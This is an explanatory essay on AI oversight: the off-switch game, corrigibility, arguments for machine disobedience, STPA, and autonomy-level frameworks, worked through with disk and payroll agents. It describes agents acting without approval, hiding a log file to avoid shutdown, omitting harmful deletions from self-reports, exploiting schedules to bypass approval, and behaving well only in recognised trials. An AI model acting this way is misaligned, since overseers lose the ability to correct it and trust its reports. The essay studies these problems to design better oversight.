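The game has one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be negative. It can act at once without consulting her, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for her to either allow the action, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0. The robot aims to maximise her utility, but only she knows U.

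If she never errs, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth

E[max(U, 0)]

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. If the robot decides alone, the best it can get is

max(E[U], 0)

The first quantity is never smaller than the second, because she picks the better outcome in each case, while the robot has to pick one option for all cases. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative.

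*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that she agrees, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure she will like the hotel and gains little by asking, since booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

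The robot gains only because her answer is linked to U. It has no similar reason to let lightning switch it off, because lightning doesn't strike more often when the plan is bad.

### When the human makes mistakes

Real people make mistakes, and some make many. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't have an off switch that the child can use.

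Suppose the disk agent wants to delete a folder. The deletion is worth +10 to the administrator with probability p, which is at least one half, and −10 otherwise. She chooses wrongly with probability e. If the agent waits, a good deletion goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Acting without her is worth 10(2p − 1). The agent therefore prefers waiting only if

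e < 1 − p

| The agent's confidence, p | Value of acting | Value of waiting if e = 0.1 | It prefers to wait if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.05 |

The agent's chance of being wrong if it acts is 1 − p, so it defers to the administrator only when it estimates that her chance of being wrong is lower. An administrator who errs one time in ten can therefore stop the hesitant agent, but the confident agent would prefer to act without asking her.

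It also matters what kind of mistakes she makes. Let f be the probability that she approves a bad deletion and r the probability that she refuses a good one. Waiting is then better than acting if

pr < (1 − p)(1 − f)

Careless approval alone never makes waiting worse than acting, because at worst she approves what the agent would have done anyway. But she then blocks fewer bad deletions, which leaves the agent less reason to wait, given her wrongful refusals. In the test that Willison described, people refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so f was 0.864. With p = 0.95, an agent would prefer to skip such a reviewer if she refused more than about 0.7% of good deletions.

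Asking also takes Alice's time, which the original game ignores. In the second hotel example, asking is better by only 0.5, so it becomes worse if the burden of answering exceeds that. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) accounts for such burdens. In its simplest case, the machine should ask only if the chance that the human needs to correct it, multiplied by the benefit of the correction after subtracting the burden of overseeing, exceeds the burden of asking.

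A designer could make the agent less confident so that it asks more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find, however, that a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has.

The result depends on the machine wanting what the human wants and being unsure what that is. A machine that shares the human's aim and is sure what it is should wait only for a human who never errs. Uncertainty doesn't help if the machine has a different aim. An agent that pursues free space may have no idea what the administrator wants, but it has no reason to wait for her answer, because her answer won't help it free more space. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the same criticism and points out that getting a machine to pursue a human's utility in the first place is a difficult open problem.

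### A mistake in the objective

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if designers try to give a machine this aim but get part of it wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a person values from her actions.

In Carey's example, the machine can choose a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Here θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the machine's reward function makes it maximise 2 + 52θ instead.

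The faulty machine is still uncertain about θ and still learns from the human's orders. But it prefers the risky action whatever it learns, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. In 5% of cases the error coincides with θ = 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever orders the human gives. Adding an instruction to shut down changes nothing, because the faulty machine expects more from ignoring it. A disk agent with this error would take the administrator's alarm as evidence that the folder matters to her, and treat that as a reason to delete it.

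Carey finds that hard-coding the machine to obey the shutdown instruction helps a great deal, letting the human get an average of 0.9. But the problem returns if the machine can avoid the situation in which the instruction takes effect. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't reliably fix this. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward only makes up for what the machine would have gained by continuing, the result depends on whether avoiding the shutdown button leaves it slightly better or slightly worse off.

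None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the machine has the right model of what the human might want. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers got something wrong.

### What only the machine can see

Even a machine with exactly the right objective may do best by not asking the human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The code suits either an old or a new version of the operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and only the human knows which version she is running. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

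| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. They can do better if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4. Even though she makes no mistakes and they want the same thing, the best plan has the assistant run the code without asking her half the time.

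The assistant could remedy this by telling her which type of code it has. She can then approve only the two good combinations, so always asking is worth (3 + 5)/4, or 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that can tell the human everything it has observed can always defer to her without loss.

Partly closing the information gap between a human and a machine can make the machine ask for permission less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, so she is better off, but someone who judged safety by how often the machine asks would think things had got worse. Letting the machine send a few more messages can have the same effect. Messages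 may also leave part of the gap open, because a disk agent may have read every file on the server, and no request the administrator has time to read can include all of that.

### Listening without obeying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth points out that the theorem covers only agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcome, and an agent that follows one may turn down information because it could be misleading. Designers might want such an agent, since many people are cautious in this way. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a machine that understood its own limits couldn't be certain of doing it correctly.

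Neth's other argument applies even to a machine that always values information. Suppose the assistant in the second hotel example thinks that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, because of a bad phone line, a lie or self-deception. Asking and then doing as she says is worth

40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40, the value of booking without asking, once ε exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, a refusal would still be genuine about 84% of the time. But booking against her wishes leaves her only 5 worse off, while booking after a refusal that isn't genuine is worth 45 to her on average. After hearing "no", the assistant therefore expects the booking to be worth about 2.8 and makes it anyway. Listening to her doesn't reduce the value it can expect to achieve.

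This may be reasonable if the assistant's initial beliefs about Alice were reasonable. Neth objects that the game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and that getting those initial beliefs right is presumably just as hard. Neth grants that nothing in the design of language models obviously makes them follow rules like these. The results apply to a language-model agent only as far as such a rule predicts its choices, and how well it predicts them may vary from task to task.

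### When obedience does harm

A machine may serve a person better by overruling her. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that carries out every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and acts on its best estimate, and proves that the ideal version of the second robot does better on average unless the person always gives the best order. Suppose the administrator has told the disk agent many times to keep payroll records for seven years, then mistypes a date in a delete command so that it would delete last year's. An obedient agent would delete them, while one that had learned from her earlier orders would not.

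The proof assumes that the robot's model covers everything the person cares about. When Milli and colleagues left some of those features out of the model in simulations, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than a blindly obedient one. The missing features are a problem for anyone relying on the machine's judgement, because a machine whose model omits much of what matters to her is also too ready to overrule her.

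Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks how often its model would have led it to follow a first order. If this doesn't happen often enough, the model is probably missing something and the robot should stay obedient. They think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over this kind of disobedience, which Milli and colleagues argue is a feature and Carey argues is a bug.

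Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey an order to cross the road when a car is coming. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, wants machines to have a similar ability, and describes five steps towards it. The machine keeps track of standing goals, such as the handler's safety. It interprets the current order, infers the plan behind it, and checks whether that plan fits the goals. If it doesn't, the machine mediates, which can mean suggesting another route, asking a question or, if necessary, refusing.

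Mirsky assumes for now that the machine's objectives fully match those of its human teammates and that human designers keep ultimate control. Mirsky also warns that people could exploit a machine's ability to disobey to get around its safeguards. Some of the examples depend heavily on the first assumption. In one, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document even after the user has dismissed the suggestion. If the lawyer had a reason for the odd wording, the program has altered the document against the lawyer's wishes.

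A guide dog that wrongly refuses to cross usually delays its handler by a few seconds, but if the disk agent wrongly ignores a "stop", the files may be permanently lost. The case for disobedience is therefore usually stronger when a machine refuses to act than when it refuses to stop, although stopping isn't always safer, as the toddler's car shows.

### Accepting correction whatever the machine believes

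In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a machine that would accept correction even if it thought the correction was a mistake. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite its default incentives to resist. It must at least tolerate attempts to change it or switch it off, and must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report them. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

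"Corrigibility" had already considered making the machine uncertain about its utility function, and argued that this wasn't enough. Suppose a machine is supposed to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know what produces it. The programmers expect to correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The machine might instead investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist being switched off because that would stop it drugging people.

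Corrigibility is hard to build because the machine compares what it gets if someone presses the shutdown button with what it gets otherwise. Suppose the disk agent expects 100 from finishing its task and 60 from shutting down on request, and there is a 50% chance that the administrator presses the button. It expects 80 on average. If it can hide a worrying log file at a cost of 5 to its task and so cut the chance to 10%, it expects

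0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5

so it hides the file. If shutting down were worth 150 instead, it would gain by getting her to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. Setting both values at 100 removes both incentives, but also leaves the agent with no particular reason to keep the button working.

Later results suggest that the difficulty is fairly general. *The shutdown problem* (2024) presents three theorems suggesting that an agent can satisfy a few harmless-looking conditions and still often stop people from pressing its shutdown button, or get them to press it, even when it has to give something up to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function of the usual kind can meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria across a class of environments that includes opportunities to tamper with the reward. It proposes using several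 separate objectives instead, with safety ranked strictly above the task.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a formal definition of accepting correction, based on the machine's behaviour instead of its intentions. The machine must shut down when told to. It must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever one would be better given what she knows. And it must be cautious, so that shutting it down at any point does no harm on average. The disk agent that sends its notices at three in the morning may obey every veto it receives, but it fails the second condition. An agent that made itself the only thing keeping payroll running would fail the third, because switching it off would stop payroll.

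Carey and Everitt prove that a machine that meets all three conditions is beneficial on average. They also explain why a machine's good judgement is no substitute for human control. A chatbot might manipulate its user and ignore what she tells it, but correctly work out when she would be better off without it and shut down at those moments. It would serve her well until she simply wanted it to obey her, which she could not make it do.

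Vigilance and caution are defined by what is good for the human, so a machine would need to know her values to be sure of meeting these conditions. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as favouring actions that people can reverse. They also say that human control does not solve every problem, because users may ask for harmful things.

Another approach is to train the machine to ask. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, the agent's reason to defer comes from the rewards it learned from, so it doesn't need built-in uncertainty about the human. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), some researchers expect that rewarding deference during training will make it stable, but no result has settled the question.

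The arguments for disobedience and for corrigibility mostly concern different cases. Milli and colleagues and Mirsky show what a machine with the right objective could achieve if it sometimes overruled people. Corrigibility protects people when the objective is wrong. A machine can't use its own confidence to determine which case it is in, because Carey's faulty machine would have just as much confidence that the human was mistaken. It therefore makes sense to allow disobedience where people have good independent evidence that the objective is right, as with an emergency brake, and to require obedience to a "stop" where they don't. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for this by requiring only that, in specified circumstances, a machine not try to prevent shutdown requests, since different behaviour may be desirable in others.

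### Approval on the ten-level scale

Level 5 assumes that the machine will respect the need for the person's approval. In the off-switch game, whether it does so depends on its objective, its confidence and its opinion of her.

An agent's actual level can therefore change while its settings stay the same. Suppose the administrator is wrong one time in ten. When the disk agent is new and 60% sure that a typical deletion is right, it has good reason to wait for her. After a year of watching what she keeps, it may be 95% sure, and by its own estimate would do better to go ahead without her. If the software enforces approval, the agent still can't delete the folder directly, but it has a reason to look for a way around the rule, such as using the schedule for removing old files. At level 6, it has the same reason to look for a way around the ten minutes she has for a veto.

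The scale also doesn't account for an agent's useful refusal. If a user approves deleting a folder and the agent then discovers that payroll needs it, level 5 calls for the agent to delete it anyway. She would presumably want it to stop and tell her. Only level 10 mentions a machine that ignores the person, but an agent can do so at any level if nothing prevents it. As long as she approves everything, she can't tell whether the agent would accept her refusal or overrule it.

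## What would an autonomy framework have to add?

The administrator would like to know how her agent will respond to a refusal before she has to refuse something important. She can't learn that from a rating of 1 to 10. Researchers have proposed many additions to the scale and several replacements for it. One way to compare them is by whether they cover what the machine is trying to achieve and, if so, what evidence they rely on.

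### Observable, predictable and directable

Engineers have many methods for getting people and machines to work together, including supervisory control, adjustable autonomy and function allocation (deciding who does which job). In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues object that all of these still use levels of autonomy to judge the machine and divide the work. Their alternative, coactive design, starts from what people and machines need from each other during a job. In the fuller version that Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, a machine should be observable, predictable and directable, meaning that people can see what it is doing, anticipate what it will do next and change its course.

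A disk agent could meet all three requirements. It could show the administrator which folders it is considering, clean up at the same time every day and stop when she tells it to. That would improve on level 6, which gives her only a notice and ten minutes to veto the action.

Predictability also nearly covers the objective. If an objective is the outcome that best predicts a system's choices, anyone who can predict those choices in every situation effectively knows the objective. But the administrator can check her predictions only in situations that have already come up. For example, the CoinRun agent was easy to predict until the researchers moved the coin.

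Observability is less useful when the agent selects what she observes. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent pursues free space instead of a healthy server. An agent of that kind would make a harmful deletion in 80% of months, and a good one never would. If a separate monitor records every deletion and she recognises the harmful ones, a month without any lowers the 10% to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

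A second clean month lowers the probability to about 0.4%. Suppose instead the agent compiles the record itself and would leave out any harmful deletion. Both kinds of agent then produce a clean record every month, so the probability stays at 10% however long she watches. She may still feel more confident after a year because she will have read a lot about what the agent did, and all of it may be true.

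Poor observability also weakens coactive design's other two requirements, predictability and directability. The operator predicts the agent's behaviour from what she has seen, and redirects it only when she sees a reason to. Coactive design doesn't require the information to come from the agent, so a designer can meet the observability requirement with a separate monitor. But the designer may not think to add one when the agent reports fluently on its own work and already seems very observable.

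### Accidents in which nothing broke

During a planned test, a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software's designers had programmed it to switch to another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile. It had found a better shot, as designed, but the pilot wanted to fire the dummy. Leveson and Thomas (2018) use this case in the *STPA Handbook* to show that an accident can happen even when no component has failed.

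System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards before they cause accidents. Nancy Leveson set out the theory behind it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), where she treats safety as a problem of control and not only of preventing failures. She also separates safety from reliability. A valve can be reliable by itself, but whether it is safe depends on the plant around it.

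An analysis of the disk agent would have four steps. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as staff going unpaid, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as payroll files going missing. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and who gets information from whom. Next they look for control actions that could be unsafe. For example, the administrator might fail to veto the agent's proposal to delete the payroll files, veto a harmless deletion and cause the disk to fill up, veto a deletion after the ten minutes have run out, or suspend the agent for too short a time. Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each of these failures.

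STPA allows for machines with goals. According to Leveson, a controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of whatever it controls and a way to observe it. The administrator controls the disk agent, but the agent controls the disk, so the agent must have a goal too. But the usual prompts for STPA's final step direct the analyst to things other than the controller's goal. Thomas (2019), in *STPA Introduction*, lists a controller that believes something false, an algorithm that doesn't enforce a constraint, incorrect feedback and a failed sensor. In a later version of the slides, Thomas (2023) models a controller as a set of beliefs and an algorithm that uses them to choose actions.

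The example on those slides is a spacecraft that treated vibration in its legs as a landing and shut down its engines in mid-air, which a correct belief would have prevented. An agent that pursues free space may have no false beliefs to correct, so the analyst would have to think, unprompted, to list its objective as a flaw in the algorithm.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) supply such a prompt in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They list causes of accidents that are specific to AI. In one scenario, the AI's goals differ from those its designer intended and its controller assumes, so it obeys a shutdown command only when obeying doesn't interfere with its own goals. They classify this as a failure of the controller's model, so the machine's objective is one of the facts a supervisor can be wrong about. That classification seems right. However,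 they say their framework doesn't attempt to address alignment, and the scenario includes no way to find out which goals a particular machine has.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside an AI company. They reconstructed a generic company from public documents and assumed it already had sandboxes, automated monitoring and human review. Using STPA, they showed how a command to stop the agent could come too late because the company's procedure was slow or the warning was waiting in a queue.

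A second method is to examine published plans for gaps. The plans name somebody who can expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who can cut it back. They also describe the rules for what agents may access and which commands they may run, without naming anyone who keeps those rules up to date. The companies may well have people in both roles and not mention them.

The third method looks for ways ordinary work can gradually weaken good controls. For example, reviewers receive the agent's code together with its explanation, so they tend to confirm what the agent says it meant to do instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues think this would affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time. Upgrading the model can also suddenly change the agent's behaviour while the monitoring is still tuned to the old model.

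This third method assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so it doesn't cover an agent that adapts its behaviour to evade monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues also had no operational data, so they couldn't confirm that any of these problems occur in practice.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA, their own method, found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, along with many others, and at much lower cost. Its clear advantage here is that an analyst can write down a constraint such as "the payroll files must exist whenever payroll runs" and look for anything that could violate it, without knowing the agent's objective. Analysts using STPA can still ask what the machine is trying to achieve, but less depends on the answer, and they need evidence from elsewhere to answer it.

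### Applying human factors to machines that don't exist yet

In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, the human-factors researcher Paul Salmon and his co-authors considered how fifteen categories of method from his field could help in designing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a broad range of human-like abilities. Their example was "Prometheus", a fictional AGI invented by the physicist Max Tegmark. They concluded that all fifteen categories could contribute, though some methods would need extending.

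Later studies included full analyses. In one, McLean and colleagues imagined an AGI that manages a road transport system and analysed it with a method called EAST Broken Links. The analyst maps the tasks, the people and machines, and the information that passes between them, then asks what would happen if those connections broke. For instance, an AGI that didn't receive news of a crash might keep sending traffic towards it. McLean and colleagues identified 363 risks this way.

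In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, Baber and colleagues applied the same method to an imagined uncrewed, AGI-based combat aircraft. They added a second method, which breaks nodes in a description of the system that covers everything from its overall purposes to its physical parts. Because the description includes purposes, the analyst has to consider what would happen if the system stopped serving one of them. They found five categories of risk: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement.

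This work makes goal alignment an explicit category, which neither the ten-level scale nor the four-stage model does. The evidence is thin because the researchers were reasoning about machines that nobody had built. The figure of 363 is the number of problems the analysts could identify, and it doesn't measure how likely any of them are. The broken-links method can easily represent an agent that fails to report a deletion, but it is harder to apply to one that sends an accurate but selective report, because the link is working.

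### Levels for AI agents

Recent schemes for AI agents are simpler and mostly leave the objective out. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. They separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that runs unattended but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. The framework thus includes intention, but an agent's level doesn't depend on what it intends. The "user" can also be another AI, so the approver at level 4 might be a second agent whose objective is just as uncertain.

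Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which an outside body would issue to tell other developers and agents how an agent behaves. A certificate would be a sensible place to record the goals an agent seems to pursue and the method used to identify them.

Lassiter and Bent treat goal-directed behaviour as a separate dimension, but they define it as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. A disk agent that is excellent at maximising free space would score well on it.

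In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define five levels by how much of a program's flow the model controls. The levels range from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code. They argue that risks to people grow as people give up more control, and that nobody should build systems that can write and execute code beyond predefined constraints.

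This argument doesn't require anyone to know the machine's objective, which is a considerable strength when the objective is unknown. But much depends on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints". The paper's table of levels classes any system that creates and executes new code as fully autonomous, which would include ordinary coding agents. If constraints can make such an agent acceptable, someone has to write those constraints down.

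### A level 6 assignment, rewritten

Suppose a company's nightly payroll run takes four hours and sometimes isn't finished by morning. The company tells a coding agent to speed up the run and assigns the agent to level 6. The agent announces each change to the program, and the change takes effect after thirty minutes unless the engineer on duty objects.

The agent notices that the program looks up every employee's tax code each night, and proposes storing the codes instead. This saves almost an hour. The change passes all the tests, because the employees in the test data never change tax codes. The notice reads "store tax codes to avoid repeated lookups", which is true and sounds harmless, so the engineer lets the thirty minutes run out. From then on, anybody whose tax code changes gets the wrong pay.

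The company could have written this instead:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective given | Finish the nightly run within one hour, with every payment the same to the penny. If that is impossible, stop and say so. |
| Evidence that the agent pursues it | In 60 trial jobs, the agent could have saved time by changing somebody's pay, and never did. It may have recognised some of the jobs as trials. |
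| Information that doesn't depend on the agent | A separate program recalculates the past year's payments with the old and new code and lists every difference. The engineer sees this list and the code itself before the agent's explanation. The agent can't alter either program's results or the record of run times. |
| What the agent may do without approval | Work freely on a copy. Put up to ten changes a day into use, each after two working hours' notice, if the comparison finds no differences. Anything that affects tests, schedules or permissions needs a yes. |
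| What reduces its authority | A wrong payment, a change missing from a notice, a new version of the model, or a week in which the engineer opens fewer than nine notices in ten. Any of these moves the agent to level 5. The engineer can also move it there at any time, but only the payroll manager can restore level 6. |

The comparison would catch the change to the tax codes because some employees' codes will have changed during the past year. A comparison covering only last month might miss it. The first row may also prevent the mistake, since an agent that understands payments must stay the same has a reason to check whether tax codes ever change.

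Several other entries address problems that Carlucci and colleagues describe. The engineer sees the code before the agent's explanation so that the explanation influences her judgement less. A new model doesn't get its predecessor's privileges until somebody has tested it. A named person can reduce the agent's authority, a role that Carlucci and colleagues couldn't find in the published frameworks.

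If each change takes fifteen minutes to review properly, the limit of ten changes a day keeps the engineer's review time to two and a half hours. Without the limit, the agent might propose 40 changes a day, which would take ten hours to review. She can review at most 32 in an eight-hour day, so at least eight would take effect without a proper review. If the agent sped up and proposed 80, that number would rise to 48, although the assigned level would still be 6.

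The 60 successful trials are weaker evidence than they look. If the agent took the shortcut in 5% of such jobs, the chance of seeing none in 60 trials would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

The trials are therefore good evidence that the true rate is below about 5%, at least for similar jobs. But if one change a day offers a tempting shortcut, a 5% rate still means one bad change every 20 working days. The real rate could also be higher if the agent behaves better when it recognises a trial. The company can't rely on this row alone, so the assignment also needs the comparison.

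Leveson's distinction between active and passive controls helps show which entries are most dependable. An active control works only if somebody or something detects a problem, measures it, interprets it and responds before the loss occurs. The engineer's veto is active, so all four steps have to happen within the notice period. A passive control protects people simply by being there, like a cabinet whose door cuts the power when it opens. Denying the agent access to the comparison program is closer to a passive control, because it works even when the engineer is unavailable.

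The rewritten assignment is still vulnerable to a strategic agent, which could write code that behaves correctly on last year's data and differently on tonight's. The comparison would not reveal this, so the engineer would have to spot the trick in the code. Only the second row directly addresses whether the agent would try this, and it is the hardest row to fill in well.

### In defence of a single number

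The ten-level scale was meant to describe how a person and a machine can share a decision, so its defenders could fairly say that it was never intended to do any of this. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The scale is accurate as a description, since the payroll agent was at level 6.

They could also point out that each addition makes a framework harder to use. Applying ten levels to each of the four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish gives 10,000 combinations. Adding five items with three possible entries each brings the total to 2.43 million. Nobody will compare that many designs, so people will fill in most of the entries from habit.

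The history of function allocation supports this worry. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a debate about levels of automation, recall that Fitts and colleagues saw in 1951 that comparing people with machines would require data on human performance. Price, reviewing the methods nearly 35 years later, still found a "general weakness of applicability" in them, which presumed that such data would exist. A framework that demands evidence of a machine's objective could fail for the same reason, because engineers would agree that the evidence was important but not supply it.

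More thorough methods also make agreement harder. Two engineers can usually agree within a minute that an agent is at level 6. Carlucci and colleagues kept their model simple, yet they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies just by reviewing the published plans. They acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards in the same documents.

The payroll example supports part of this defence. The rewritten assignment still uses the scale, and "moves the agent to level 5" is the quickest way to say what should happen after a wrong payment. A long form would waste time for an agent that sorts screenshots. But the defence applies to the scale as a description, and the company used the scale as an assignment. Both versions of the assignment put the agent at level 6, but only the rewritten one would have caught the change to the tax codes.

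Some of the extra rows take more work to fill in than others. The objective, the permissions and the conditions for reducing authority might take an afternoon to write. The comparison program takes more work, though a company that changes its payroll software should probably have one anyway. The trials take the most, so a small company may have to write "none" under evidence. That entry is still useful to the payroll manager, who can then keep the agent at level 5 or rely more heavily on the comparison.
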